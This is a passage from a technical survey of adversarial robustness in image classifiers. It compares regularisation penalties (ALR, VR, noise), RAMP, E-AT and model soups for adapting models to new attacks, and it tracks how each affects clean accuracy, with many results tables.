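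More importantly, the theorem does not explain why penalising movement under one attack should help against another. If both attacks can leave the image unchanged, the loss under attack 2 is at least the clean loss, so the bound holds without r₂. In the example above, StAdv's 0.9 alone limits the gap to about 1.3. A penalty applied only to l2 attacks lowers the l2 term, which the bound doesn't need. It lowers the StAdv term only if stability under l2 attacks happens to carry over to StAdv.

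Experiments are needed to show whether it carries over. Dai and colleagues finetuned an l2 model for robustness to StAdv for 25 epochs and tracked both sides of the corollary, which are the gap between union loss and clean loss and the measured movement of the outputs. The two rose and fell together, and both were much lower with a penalty. Both grew during finetuning in every run. With a penalty, the gap grew because union loss fell more slowly than clean loss, whereas without one, union loss rose while clean loss fell.

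### Adversarial l2 regularisation and related penalties

Adversarial l2 regularisation (ALR) penalises the movement r directly. The training objective becomes

$$L_{\mathrm{reg}} = L + \lambda R_{\mathrm{ALR}}, \qquad R_{\mathrm{ALR}} = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} \max_{x' \in T(x_i)} \lVert h(x') - h(x_i)\rVert_2$$

where L is the ordinary adversarial training loss, m is the number of images and λ sets the strength of the penalty. T is the set for the initial attack during initial training. During finetuning, it is the set for whichever attack the training uses on that batch.

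The penalty needs a second search, because the image that moves the outputs furthest may not be the one with the highest loss. If the program draws StAdv for a batch, it first runs ten steps of StAdv to raise the classification loss. It then runs StAdv's optimisation again to raise the distance between the attacked and clean outputs. If the average classification loss is 1.2, the average distance is 0.8 and λ is 0.5, the program updates the weights to lower a total loss of 1.2 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 1.6.

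A full second search would roughly double the computation needed for the attacks, so Dai and colleagues use a single step instead. A single step usually finds less than the maximum distance, so the penalty is an underestimate. In their first CIFAR-10 sequence, the penalty makes a round of error-weighted finetuning take 26% to 45% longer.

ALR closely resembles TRADES, which Zhang and colleagues proposed in 2019. TRADES measures the change in the model's outputs by the KL divergence between class probabilities, while ALR uses the Euclidean distance between the raw outputs. The two measures can differ greatly when the model is confident. If an attack changes the outputs for two classes from (5, −5) to (3, −3), the probability of the first class falls only from 99.995% to 99.75%. The KL divergence is about 0.002, but the distance is 2.8. ALR therefore still has an effect on images that the model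 classifies confidently.

Variation regularisation (VR), which Dai and two co-authors introduced in 2022, penalises the largest distance between the outputs for any two altered versions of an image. ALR measures only how far an attack can move the outputs from those for the unaltered image. VR is at least as large as ALR, because one of the two versions may be the unaltered image, and at most twice as large, by the triangle inequality.

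The penalties that take the least compute require no search. They measure how much the outputs change when Gaussian or uniform noise is added to the image. Random noise rarely points in the direction in which the outputs change most, so a small noise penalty does not guarantee that r is small.

### Robustness to attacks the model has not seen

The largest effect of ALR appears before any finetuning. Dai and colleagues trained two WideResNet-28-10s against l2 attacks on CIFAR-10, one with ALR at λ = 1. The table gives accuracies in percent.

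| Initial training | l2 | StAdv | l-infinity | ReColor | Union of four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| l2 | 69.70 | 2.08 | 28.41 | 44.94 | 1.24 |
| l2 with ALR | 69.84 | 48.23 | 34.00 | 65.46 | 31.27 |

Neither model was trained on StAdv, but ALR raises accuracy against it by 46 points. Union accuracy with ALR is also well above the 10% minimum in the earlier example of a defender facing a new attack.

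The size of this effect depends heavily on the penalty's strength. In separate experiments, StAdv accuracy was 0.79% without ALR, 2.27% at λ = 0.1, 4.29% at λ = 0.2 and 17.44% at λ = 0.5. None of these runs used λ = 1, so they do not confirm the 48.23% figure.

Accuracy under StAdv also varies between experiments for reasons other than λ. Dai and colleagues trained an l-infinity model without a penalty in each of two experiments, and its accuracy was 14.87% in one and 6.34% in the other. The StAdv test is less thorough than AutoAttack, and a penalty that flattens the outputs could weaken the attack further without adding as much real robustness. The l-infinity gain is smaller, at 5.6 points, but more reliable because it was measured with the full AutoAttack.

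The separate experiments compare all four penalties on twelve attacks: the four above and eight others, such as artificial snow, JPEG compression and elastic warping. The first three columns of numbers are for models trained against l2, and the last three for models trained against l-infinity.

| Penalty | l2 | StAdv | Union of twelve | l-infinity | StAdv | Union of twelve |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
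| None | 70.02 | 0.79 | 0.10 | 50.98 | 6.34 | 1.31 |
| ALR | 70.29 | 17.44 | 5.94 | 51.47 | 19.50 | 5.52 |
| VR | 70.38 | 13.41 | 5.40 | 51.53 | 18.98 | 5.08 |
| Uniform noise | 66.66 | 26.22 | 6.23 | 40.59 | 42.25 | 8.36 |
| Gaussian noise | 68.19 | 16.54 | 4.18 | 46.12 | 34.57 | 6.28 |

Uniform noise gives the highest union accuracy in both cases, but it lowers robustness to the training attack by 3.4 points for l2 and 10.4 for l-infinity. ALR and VR keep that robustness. Even the best model resists all twelve attacks on fewer than one image in ten.

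ALR also cannot make up for a poor choice of initial attack. Dai and colleagues trained a model against each of the other ten attacks with ALR at λ = 0.5. The best two models, trained on JPEG compression and ReColor, had union accuracies of 3.39% and 2.27%. The other eight were all below 0.1%. For the model trained on snow, the penalty lowered accuracy under snow itself, from 92.02% to 83.83%.

### Effects in finetuning

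With ALR, finetuning the l2 model on StAdv alone lowers its l2 accuracy by 7.62 points, from 69.84% to 62.22%, compared with 24.25 points without ALR. Accuracy under StAdv is also higher, at 61.5% rather than 54.5%. Part of the improvement comes from the model's initial training, in which Dai and colleagues also used ALR. The model already had 48.23% accuracy under StAdv before finetuning, so it had much less to learn.

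The table shows union accuracy over the known attacks as the sequence continues. Each arrow points from the result without ALR to the result with it.

| Newest attack | Newest attack only | Error-weighted replay |
|---|---|---|
| StAdv | 41.05 → 55.04 | 48.13 → 55.83 |
| l-infinity | 7.95 → 36.66 | 28.96 → 35.68 |
| ReColor | 2.49 → 19.20 | 29.44 → 34.92 |

In the first two rounds, ALR performs about as well without replay as with it. In the third round, finetuning on ReColor alone lowers StAdv accuracy from 47.33% to 25.77% and l-infinity accuracy from 42.08% to 27.43%. ALR slows forgetting, but a defender who can still run the old attacks should also replay them.

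With replay, the gain after the last round is 5.5 points, mostly from StAdv, where accuracy rises from 44.81% to 58.5%. Accuracy under l-infinity hardly changes. Before finetuning, the regularised model already had a union accuracy of 31.27% over all four attacks, and three rounds added less than four points.

In the second sequence, which starts with l-infinity, the later rounds reduced union accuracy. After finetuning with ALR on l-infinity and StAdv, the model had a union accuracy of 44.03% over all four attacks, although it had never trained on ReColor or l2. This is the highest four-attack figure in Dai and colleagues' CIFAR-10 experiments. Adding ReColor to the finetuning lowered it to 40.69%, and then adding l2 lowered it to 38.24%, so the defender would have done better to skip both updates. Error-weighted sampling gave batches to two attacks that the model already resisted fairly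 well, and accuracy under StAdv fell from 64.13% to 55.55%.

### Using a penalty in only one stage

To separate the two stages, Dai and colleagues ran an experiment on ImageNette with the same twelve attacks. They started with twelve models, each trained against one attack without a penalty, and finetuned each model separately for each of the twelve attacks, using error-weighted sampling. This gives 144 pairs of initial and new attacks, including twelve in which the new attack is a stronger version of the initial one. They ran the finetuning for every pair both with and without a penalty.

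Using ALR only during finetuning raised union accuracy by at least one point for most pairs of attacks. The largest gains mentioned are 8.66 points for a StAdv model finetuned on the Kaleidoscope attack and 7.85 points for an l2 model finetuned on the snow attack. VR also raised union accuracy, but less consistently.

These gains do not always come from better robustness to the initial attack. ALR generally raised accuracy under the new attack, but accuracy under the initial attack rose for some attack pairs and fell for others, and it generally fell when the new attack was l-infinity. The smaller l2 drop in the CIFAR-10 sequence therefore does not show that ALR in finetuning reliably preserves robustness to earlier attacks. Some of that benefit probably came from the better starting model.

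When Dai and colleagues used a penalty only in initial training and then finetuned without one, union accuracy also improved for most pairs. All four penalties helped, but ALR and VR helped more consistently than random noise.

Random noise had the opposite effect in finetuning, where it lowered union accuracy for many pairs. Noise penalties tend to reduce robustness to the attacks used in training. In initial training, that is only one attack, and the model gains robustness to many others, but in finetuning with replay, it is every attack the defender has to resist. A defender with little compute could use noise in initial training and ALR afterwards, although ALR is the safer choice for initial training too if the first attack is also the hardest.

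### Where ALR adds little

The CIFAR-10 sequence that starts with l2 is one of the more favourable cases. The table shows union accuracy over all four attacks after all three finetuning rounds, without and with ALR.

| Dataset | First attack | Newest attack only | Error-weighted replay |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | l2 | 2.49 → 19.20 | 29.44 → 34.92 |
| CIFAR-10 | l-infinity | 15.78 → 24.19 | 37.23 → 38.24 |
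| ImageNette | l2 | 22.55 → 35.62 | 36.31 → 42.62 |
| ImageNette | l-infinity | 50.29 → 42.96 | 50.55 → 51.95 |
| CIFAR-100 | l2 | 1.42 → 3.83 | 10.57 → 8.11 |
| CIFAR-100 | l-infinity | 9.92 → 7.99 | 15.83 → 15.96 |

With replay, ALR adds five or six points on CIFAR-10 and ImageNette when the first attack is l2, but only about one point when it is l-infinity. An l-infinity model is already more robust to the other attacks, so the penalty helps less. MAX without a penalty does better than error-weighted sampling with ALR in five of the six cases. Dai and colleagues did not combine MAX with ALR.

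Longer finetuning increases the benefit on CIFAR-10. With 25 epochs per round instead of ten, the gain from ALR with replay is 5.6 points in the first sequence and 3.2 in the second.

On CIFAR-100, ALR helps little at any stage. In initial training against l2, it raises StAdv accuracy only from 4.21% to 6.16%. It can also do serious harm in finetuning without replay. When an l-infinity model is finetuned on StAdv alone, its l-infinity accuracy falls to 15.43% without ALR and to 3.81% with it. ALR penalises only movement under StAdv in that round, so nothing in the loss protects robustness to l-infinity.

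Dai and colleagues attribute the weak results to the difficulty of CIFAR-100, where even clean accuracy is only 60% to 70%. The penalty strength λ could also matter. They varied it on CIFAR-10 and ImageNette but not on CIFAR-100, where the model outputs a hundred numbers instead of ten, so the same λ may have a different effect.

Regularisation can also penalise the network's internal features instead of its final outputs. The theorem extends to this case, because the last layer of a typical network is linear and can stretch a distance between features only by a limited factor. In the first CIFAR-10 sequence, the best version ended with a union accuracy of 37.15%, compared with 34.92% for ordinary ALR, but it reduced clean accuracy more.

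### Pairing the outputs under two attacks

ALR compares an attacked image with the clean one. RAMP, the method of Jiang and Singh, compares two attacked versions of the same image, one using the norm the model already resists and one using the norm it has to learn. It trains the model to respond to both in the same way.

For an l-infinity model that must learn l1, the program runs both attacks on every image in the batch. It keeps the images that the model classifies correctly under l-infinity and computes the KL divergence between the model's class probabilities under the two attacks:

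$$L_{\mathrm{KL}} = \frac{1}{n_c}\sum_{i=1}^{n_c} \mathrm{KL}\big(p_\infty(x_i)\,\Vert\,p_1(x_i)\big), \qquad L_{\mathrm{RAMP}} = L_{\mathrm{MAX}} + \lambda L_{\mathrm{KL}}$$

where n_c is the number of images kept and L_MAX is the usual loss on the worse of the two attacks, over the whole batch. In finetuning, λ is 0.5. Suppose a two-class model gives the correct class a probability of 70% under l-infinity and 20% under l1. The KL divergence is 0.58 and the worse loss is 1.61, so the image contributes 1.61 + 0.5 × 0.58 = 1.90. If the model had been wrong under l-infinity, the image would have contributed only the loss, because there would be no robustness to preserve.

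Jiang and Singh choose the two norms whose balls have the largest volume, because a larger ball gives the attacker more room. At the usual CIFAR-10 limits they choose l-infinity and l1, but the l2 ball is larger than the l1 ball. A cube with the same volume as the ball would have sides of 0.063 for l-infinity, 0.037 for l2 and 0.021 for l1. Their choice is still sensible, for the same reason that E-AT can leave out l2.

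The table compares RAMP with E-AT on l-infinity models, using Jiang and Singh's runs of both. An asterisk marks models trained with extra images. The two WideResNet-28-10s come from different research groups.

| Starting model | l-infinity, E-AT → RAMP | l1, E-AT → RAMP | Union, E-AT → RAMP |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet-70-16* | 54.4 → 54.7 | 58.0 → 57.9 | 51.6 → 53.3 |
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet-28-10* (first) | 51.8 → 55.9 | 53.3 → 55.7 | 47.9 → 52.7 |
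| CIFAR-10, WideResNet-28-10* (second) | 54.4 → 55.9 | 56.0 → 56.0 | 50.5 → 52.9 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-50 | 46.5 → 47.0 | 45.3 → 46.5 | 41.6 → 43.3 |
| ImageNet, XCiT-S | 38.1 → 35.7 | 23.8 → 30.0 | 23.4 → 29.1 |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 26.9 → 25.1 | 18.8 → 22.4 | 17.8 → 20.9 |

The pairing's effect is clearest in the WideResNet-70-16. Its l-infinity and l1 accuracies hardly change and its l2 accuracy falls by two points, yet its union accuracy rises by 1.7 points. The model fails on about as many images under each attack as before, but more of those images are the same across attacks.

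On ImageNet, the gain comes from higher l1 robustness, while robustness to the original l-infinity attack falls slightly. The E-AT runs in this comparison scored lower than Croce and Hein's, which reached 21.7% on the ResNet-50, above RAMP's 20.9%. On XCiT-S, RAMP is still 2.4 points ahead of Croce and Hein's result.

RAMP's advantage over MAX is smaller than its advantage over E-AT. On a ResNet-18 finetuned for three epochs, RAMP reached 42.9% union accuracy, or 43.1% with λ = 1.5, compared with 42.2% for MAX and 42.6% for MSD. When Jiang and Singh raised the l2 limit from 0.5 to 1.5, RAMP reached 36.9%, MAX 36.6% and E-AT 31.5%. E-AT fell behind because it never trains on l2, the hardest attack at that limit. RAMP's loss already contains a MAX term, so these results suggest the pairing term adds less than a point of union accuracy.

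RAMP benefits more than E-AT from longer finetuning. On the ResNet-18, E-AT hardly improves after five epochs, while RAMP rises from 43.6% after five epochs to 44.9% after fifteen. RAMP takes about twice as long per epoch as E-AT because it runs two attacks on every image.

When training from random weights, RAMP adds a second component, gradient projection. In each epoch, the program trains one copy of the network on clean images and another on attacked images, starting from the same weights. It then compares the two changes in weights, layer by layer. If they point in broadly similar directions, it scales the clean change by the cosine of the angle between them. Otherwise it discards the clean change for that layer. The new weights are

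$$\theta_{\text{new}} = \theta + \beta\,g_{\text{clean, kept}} + (1-\beta)\,g_{\text{attacked}}, \qquad \beta = 0.5$$

For a ResNet-18 trained only against l-infinity, this step raises robust accuracy from 47.4% to 48.3%. Jiang and Singh's finetuning algorithm does not include it, so it did not affect the finetuning results above.

RAMP also appears to help against unseen attacks. Jiang and Singh tested WideResNet-28-10s on six attacks not used in training, including fog, snow and changes to at most nine pixels. Union accuracy over the six was 26.1% for RAMP, 24.4% for MAX, 21.9% for E-AT and 19.1% for a model trained only on l-infinity attacks. A model designed to handle naturally degraded images, such as blurred or noisy ones, classified 91.1% of those images correctly but had a union accuracy of 0.0% over the six attacks.

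### The best reported union accuracy

RAMP's 53.3% on the WideResNet-70-16 appears to be the highest union accuracy reported for the three norms at the usual CIFAR-10 limits. The newer results in *Robust CurveMoE*, *S2O* and *Generalist++* are not comparable because they use other datasets, limits or definitions of union accuracy.

Jiang and Singh produced the 53.3% model by finetuning a public l-infinity model with RAMP for three epochs. Gowal and colleagues had trained that public model with images beyond the standard CIFAR-10 set. Jiang and Singh started at a learning rate of 0.01 and otherwise followed Croce and Hein's schedule and use of extra images. They did not select among epochs, and tested the final weights with AutoAttack on all 10,000 test images.

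Network size contributes surprisingly little to this result. The second WideResNet-28-10 in the table reaches 52.9% with the same procedure, and each epoch takes about 24 minutes on one A100 GPU, compared with two hours for the larger network.

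## What happens to clean accuracy

A defender who adapts a model to a new attack also has to keep it accurate on ordinary inputs. Clean accuracy usually changes during finetuning, but it might have changed just as much in a model trained from scratch against the same attacks. Let A₀ be the clean accuracy of the starting model, A_F that of the finetuned model, and A_S that of a model trained from scratch for the same target. The change then splits into two parts:

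$$A_F - A_0 = (A_S - A_0) + (A_F - A_S)$$

The first part is the effect of the new target, and the second is the effect of finetuning instead of retraining.

### Three norms on a ResNet-18

Croce and Hein trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 both by finetuning and from scratch. The network has 94.4% clean accuracy with ordinary training and 83.7% with adversarial training against l-infinity attacks, so most of the accuracy loss occurs before the threat model changes. Finetuning the l-infinity model with E-AT for three epochs lowers clean accuracy by one more point, to 82.7%, while E-AT from scratch reaches 81.9%, 1.8 points below the l-infinity model. The 0.8-point difference between finetuning and training from scratch is too small to count as a real advantage, because the from-scratch result has a standard deviation of 1.4 points.

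The table gives clean accuracy for each method. Before finetuning, the three starting models have 83.7% (l-infinity), 88.2% (l2) and 87.1% (l1).

| Method | From scratch | l-infinity start | l2 start | l1 start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AVG | 84.6 | 84.2 | 86.9 | 86.0 |
| SAT | 83.9 | 83.5 | 86.8 | 85.1 |
| E-AT | 81.9 | 82.7 | 85.8 | 83.6 |
| MSD | 81.1 | 82.2 | 85.3 | 81.8 |
| MAX | 80.4 | 82.2 | 85.1 | 82.2 |

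AVG and SAT have the highest clean accuracy in every column, and MAX and MSD have the lowest. MAX and MSD train mostly on the l-infinity attack, and training on that attack lowers clean accuracy the most on CIFAR-10.

Finetuned models often have higher clean accuracy than models trained from scratch, but some have adapted less to the new threat model. Compared with training from scratch, finetuning the l-infinity model with MAX gives 1.8 points more clean accuracy and 1.8 points less union accuracy, while finetuning the l2 model with E-AT gives 3.9 points more clean accuracy and 3.0 points less union accuracy.

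Clean accuracy is measured only on the original test images, and real inputs are often lower in quality. Croce and Hein also tested WideResNet-28-10s on CIFAR-10 images with common defects such as noise and blur. The accuracy of an ordinarily trained network fell from 94.4% on the originals to 71.6% on the degraded images, while that of a network trained with E-AT fell from 79.1% to 71.3%, so the gap between them shrank from 15.3 points to 0.3. The network trained against l2 attacks had the highest accuracy on the degraded images, at 79.2%.

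### The direction of transfer

Finetuning a robust model from one norm to another can raise its clean accuracy. The table shows clean accuracy before and after finetuning for a single new norm, with three epochs on CIFAR-10 and one on ImageNet. An asterisk marks models trained with extra images. DeiT-S and XCiT-S are vision transformers.

| Starting model | Before | To l-infinity | To l2 | To l1 |
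|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet-70-16*, l-infinity | 90.7 | – | 92.8 | 92.4 |
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet-70-16*, l2 | 94.1 | 92.3 | – | 92.8 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18, l1 | 87.1 | 82.7 | 88.0 | – |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50, l-infinity | 62.9 | – | 62.9 | 57.7 |
| ImageNet, DeiT-S, l-infinity | 66.4 | – | 66.5 | 61.0 |
| ImageNet, XCiT-S, l-infinity | 72.8 | – | 71.5 | 65.8 |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50, l2 | 58.7 | 59.1 | – | 56.8 |

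On CIFAR-10, the ResNet-18s trained from scratch on one norm have clean accuracies of 88.9% for l2, 85.9% for l1 and 84.0% for l-infinity. Finetuning changes a model's clean accuracy in line with this order. The l-infinity WideResNet gains 1.7 points when finetuned to l1 and 2.1 when finetuned to l2, while the l1 ResNet-18 loses 4.4 points when finetuned to l-infinity. Part of the WideResNet's gain comes from losing robustness to l-infinity, which falls by almost half when the model is finetuned to l1.

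On ImageNet, l1 is the hardest attack at the chosen limits, and adapting to it lowers clean accuracy in every case. The l-infinity ResNet-50 loses no clean accuracy when it is finetuned for l2, but loses 5.2 points when it is finetuned for l1. E-AT finetuning for all three norms lowers its clean accuracy by 4.9 points, from 62.9% to 58.0%, so l1 probably accounts for nearly all of that drop. The two transformers lose less clean accuracy with E-AT than with finetuning on l1 alone, and DeiT-S ends at 62.6% and XCiT-S at 68.0%.

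Croce and Hein did not train an ImageNet model from scratch for all three norms, so it is unknown how much of the 4.9-point drop full retraining would have avoided. A second l-infinity ResNet-50, from another research group, fell from 68.2% to 60.1% after E-AT. The two ResNet-50s were 5.3 points apart before finetuning and 2.1 points apart afterwards, which suggests that the new threat model affects final clean accuracy more than the starting accuracy does.

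### Duration and the starting model

Some of the clean accuracy loss after a short finetuning run is temporary. The table shows clean accuracy in Croce and Hein's comparison of a robust and an ordinary starting model. Each figure comes from a single run, so the three-epoch figure differs slightly from the 82.7% average above.

| Epochs of finetuning | l-infinity start | Ordinary start |
|---|---|---|
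| 0 | 83.7 | 94.4 |
| 3 | 82.3 | 66.6 |
| 5 | 83.0 | 70.6 |
| 7 | 83.1 | 72.1 |
| 10 | 84.0 | 75.4 |
| 15 | 84.6 | 76.0 |

After fifteen epochs of finetuning, the l-infinity model is more accurate on clean images than it was before. Its clean accuracy is 4.2 points higher than that of the model trained from scratch with MAX, and its union accuracy is only 0.8 points lower. This network can therefore be finetuned for the new target without losing clean accuracy, although the finetuned model has had more training in total.

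Very short finetuning runs reduce clean accuracy the most. When Croce and Hein finetuned the l1 ResNet-18, its clean accuracy dropped from 87.1% to 78.9% in a one-epoch run and to 83.5% in a three-epoch run. A ResNet-50 trained for l-infinity went from 88.7% to 84.8% in one epoch and to 86.2% in three. This is probably because finetuning restarts at a high learning rate, which disturbs the existing weights, and a one-epoch run leaves little time at the lower rates for the network to settle. The effect is smaller on ImageNet, where an epoch has many more updates. The l2 ResNet-50 there has 56.7% clean accuracy after one epoch and 57.4% after three.

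The ordinary model's clean accuracy is down 27.8 points after three epochs. After fifteen, it is 76.0%, still 18.4 points below its original level and 5.9 points below E-AT from scratch. The model has to go from ordinary to robust classification on a schedule designed for a much smaller change.

Finetuning also gave lower clean accuracy than training from scratch on MNIST. E-AT from scratch reached 98.7%, while an l2 model finetuned with E-AT reached 96.9% after three epochs and 97.4% after five. The finetuned model's error rate after five epochs was twice that of the model trained from scratch, although finetuning used larger balls, which made the task harder.

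### From l2 to StAdv

Clean accuracy can fall much more when the new attack is outside the l-p family. In Dai and colleagues' first CIFAR-10 update, from l2 to StAdv, the model starts with a clean accuracy of 91.17% without ALR and 89.43% with it. The table shows its clean accuracy after 10 and 25 epochs of finetuning. The ALR rows use the penalty in both initial training and finetuning.

| Finetuning | 10 epochs | 25 epochs |
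|---|---|---|
| StAdv only | 80.89 | 81.21 |
| MAX on both attacks | 83.73 | 84.85 |
| Error-weighted replay | 84.70 | 86.24 |
| StAdv only, with ALR | 87.24 | 87.54 |
| Error-weighted replay, with ALR | 86.03 | 88.50 |

Models trained from scratch on l2 and StAdv together reached a clean accuracy of 87.74% with AVG, 86.18% with MAX and 84.91% with random sampling. For MAX, training for both attacks lowers clean accuracy by 5.0 points, and finetuning for ten epochs instead of training from scratch lowers it by another 2.5. With 25 epochs of finetuning, the second drop shrinks to 1.3 points. Error-weighted replay is closest to random sampling, and after ten epochs its clean accuracy is 0.2 points lower.

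Finetuning on StAdv alone lowers clean accuracy by 10.3 points, at least four more than any of the from-scratch models lost. Including l2 attacks in finetuning reduces the loss by three or four points. This may be because l2 training at a radius of 0.5 lowers clean accuracy relatively little, so batches with l2 attacks move the model back towards its earlier behaviour.

A later recovery in clean accuracy can be a sign that the model is losing robustness to earlier attacks. When Dai and colleagues continued to finetune on only the newest attack, clean accuracy rose from 80.89% to 87.99% after the l-infinity round and to 90.41% after the ReColor round. A defender who monitored only clean accuracy would have missed that the model lost almost all the robustness to StAdv it had just gained.

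### Why ALR can raise or lower clean accuracy

In the StAdv update, the model with ALR in both stages ends with clean accuracy 6.35 points higher than the model without it. But Dai and colleagues found a clear trade-off with clean accuracy when they added ALR only during finetuning, in ImageNette experiments on pairs of attacks. The two results are compatible because the StAdv model had already been trained with ALR before finetuning, while the ImageNette models had not.

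The penalty itself tends to lower clean accuracy, probably because it makes similar-looking images of different classes harder to separate. In initial training on CIFAR-10 with λ = 0.5, ALR lowers clean accuracy from 91.08% to 89.57% for an l2 model and from 85.53% to 83.18% for an l-infinity model. Uniform noise lowers it further, to 88.34% and 78.04%.

In the StAdv update, ALR lowers clean accuracy by only 1.74 points before finetuning. It also makes the model fairly robust to StAdv by the time finetuning begins, and the model then loses another 2.19 points, compared with 10.28 for the model without ALR. On ImageNette, the models that used ALR only in finetuning lacked this initial robustness and had to adapt to both the new attack and the new penalty in the same ten epochs.

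The ImageNette runs that used ALR only in initial training support this explanation. After finetuning without the penalty, those models generally had about the same clean accuracy as models never trained with it. The main exception was a drop when the initial attack was StAdv. Dai and colleagues did not report runs with ALR in only one stage for the CIFAR-10 update, so the explanation remains an inference across two datasets and two network types.

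### Setting the balance after training

Each method so far fixes the balance between clean accuracy and the various kinds of robustness during training. A defender who wants a different balance has to train again. Croce, Rebuffi and colleagues (2023), in *Seasoning Model Soups for Robustness to Adversarial and Natural Distribution Shifts*, avoid this by averaging the weights of several finetuned models. The result is called a model soup:

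$$\theta^{w} = \sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i\,\theta^{i}, \qquad \sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i = 1$$

where θⁱ contains all the weights of model i and w_i is that model's share. If a particular connection has the weight 0.4 in an l-infinity model and 0.8 in its l1 version, a soup with shares of 75% and 25% gives it the weight 0.5. The soup is a single network of the usual size, so it takes no more computation to run than either of its ingredients.

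The averaged models must come from the same robust model. Two networks trained separately may use the same connection for unrelated features, and averaging their weights would then destroy both features. After a short finetuning run, most connections presumably still have the same role. Croce and colleagues therefore train one WideResNet-28-10 on CIFAR-10 for 200 epochs against one norm, then finetune a separate copy for ten epochs against each of the other two. To choose how to mix two copies, the defender can vary the share of one from 0% to 100% in steps of 10% and keep the most robust mixture that meets the required clean accuracy. Evaluating these eleven mixtures requires no further training.

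As the share of the l1 model in the mixture grows, robustness to l1 rises smoothly and robustness to l-infinity falls. For more similar pairs, such as l2 and l-infinity, some mixtures are more robust to an attack than the model trained specifically for it. On CIFAR-10, a mixture of 90% the l-infinity model and 10% its l2 version is more robust to l-infinity attacks than the l-infinity model alone. On ImageNet, the best share of the l-infinity model is above 100%, which means the weights move slightly away from the l2 version.

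Soups are weaker when the attacks differ more. For l-infinity and l1 together, models finetuned with MAX or SAT do better than any soup. Over all three norms, the best soup has 42.0% union accuracy, compared with 47.2% for MAX. That soup uses only the l-infinity and l1 models, in line with the reasoning behind E-AT.

A soup can also include a model finetuned on unaltered images, which lets the defender control clean accuracy directly. On ImageNet, Croce and colleagues mixed three robust vision transformers with one that had 100 epochs of ordinary finetuning. One mixture reached 82.49% clean accuracy, compared with 76.88% for the l-infinity model and 82.64% for an ordinary one. They chose this mixture for its average accuracy on ImageNet and seven variants, such as sketches and degraded photographs. They did not report its accuracy under attack, and it may have kept little adversarial robustness.

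They found that about 100 labelled images from a new variant were enough to choose good shares. This might help a defender who has only a few examples of a new attack, but they tested it only on natural changes in the images. All their ingredients were either ordinary models or models robust to an l-p attack. They suggest adding a finetuned model for each new attack as it appears, but they did not test this with an attack like StAdv. They also searched only a fixed grid of shares, so they could have missed better mixtures.

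Later work addresses some of these limits. *Hyper Adversarial Tuning for Boosting Adversarial Robustness of Pretrained Large Vision Models* (2024) replaces the grid with learned shares, which can differ from layer to layer. It freezes the model weights and uses a few training images to find shares that balance clean and robust accuracy. *Deep Adversarial Defense Against Multilevel-Lp Attacks* (2024) trains a path of networks between an l-infinity model and an l1 model instead of relying on the straight line between them. Each step uses the worse of two attacks, so the method loses the main advantage of soups, that they need no further training.

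A trained path may be necessary when the two models do not share a starting point. *Bridging Mode Connectivity in Loss Landscapes and Adversarial Robustness* (2020) connected ordinary and adversarially trained networks by a path along which clean loss stayed low, but loss under attack rose to a barrier. Good clean accuracy at an intermediate point is therefore weak evidence of robustness there.

*MixedNUTS* (2024) mixes the outputs of an ordinary and a robust classifier instead of their weights, so the two networks don't have to start from the same model. The defender can adjust the mixture while the system is in use, but has to run both networks on each input. On CIFAR-10, it gives a better trade-off between clean and robust accuracy than TRADES, which requires training a new model for each setting.

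A simpler option is to train on more clean (unaltered) images. *Towards One-for-All Robustness Across a Continuum of Threat Levels* (2026) trains one model for a range of attack strengths and varies the sampling weight of clean images. Doubling that weight raised a WideResNet-28-10's clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 94.19% to 94.56%, but lowered its accuracy at an attack strength of 8/255 from 48.27% to 46.63%. With a ResNet-18, the same change raised clean accuracy from 92.08% to 92.77% and accuracy at 8/255 from 43.45% to 44.85%.

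## Large pretrained models and language-model classifiers

Many owners now build a classifier on a large pretrained model, a network already trained on a broad collection of images or text. They attach a final layer for their own classes and finetune some or all of the network. Retraining such a classifier from random weights is rarely an option, because pretraining takes far more computation than the training that follows. In *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2024) made language models much harder to attack by adversarially training them with 0.001% of the compute used for pretraining.

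For a large pretrained model, retraining "from scratch" usually means training again from the pretrained weights on data for the original task and every known attack. Finetuning means continuing to train the current classifier. Both keep the pretraining, so retraining discards only the training for the task and earlier attacks.

### Robust pretraining for vision models

Restarting from pretrained weights may work less well if those weights are not robust. Hua, Gu and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Initialization Matters for Adversarial Transfer Learning*. They took two vision transformers, ViT-B and Swin-B, each with ordinary and with adversarial pretraining on ImageNet, and adversarially finetuned all of them on other datasets. The threat model was l-infinity throughout, so the study covers adaptation to new datasets, not to new threat models.

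One study compared full finetuning with five methods that train fewer weights. Four of these train a small part of the network or a few added weights, and the fifth, linear probing, trains only the final layer. Robust pretraining gave higher robust accuracy than ordinary pretraining with every method on both CIFAR-10 and Caltech256, a dataset of everyday objects. With ordinary pretraining, none of the five exceeded 20% robust accuracy on Caltech256, and linear probing stayed below 5% on both datasets. Starting from CLIP, a model with much larger but ordinary pretraining, did not help.

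A robust starting model can still lose its robustness during finetuning. When Hua and colleagues finetuned robust models on unaltered images of Caltech256, linear probing kept robust accuracy at least 20 points higher than any other method did. A new dataset needs a new final layer, which normally starts with random weights. If the whole network trains at once, that layer's early errors can disturb the robust features beneath it.

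Robust linear initialisation (RoLI) therefore has two stages. The first freezes the pretrained network and trains only the final layer on attacked images. The second starts from that layer and finetunes the whole network, or small added modules, on attacked images as usual. The table shows Swin-B's accuracy under AutoAttack, with perturbations limited to 8/255 for the two CIFAR datasets and 4/255 for the others.

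| Dataset | Full finetuning, random final layer | Full finetuning with RoLI | Linear probing only |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 54.9 | 56.3 | 26.6 |
| CIFAR-100 | 31.8 | 32.7 | 18.4 |
| Caltech256 | 62.6 | 70.4 | 65.7 |
| CUB200 (birds) | 49.7 | 52.1 | 40.4 |
| Stanford Dogs | 42.5 | 73.5 | 73.5 |
| Average | 48.3 | 57.0 | 44.9 |

The average gain is 8.7 points, but most of it comes from Stanford Dogs, and the average over the other four datasets is 3.1 points. On Stanford Dogs, linear probing alone already reaches 73.5%, so the second stage adds nothing. Its photographs come from ImageNet, which probably explains why the pretrained features fit it so well.

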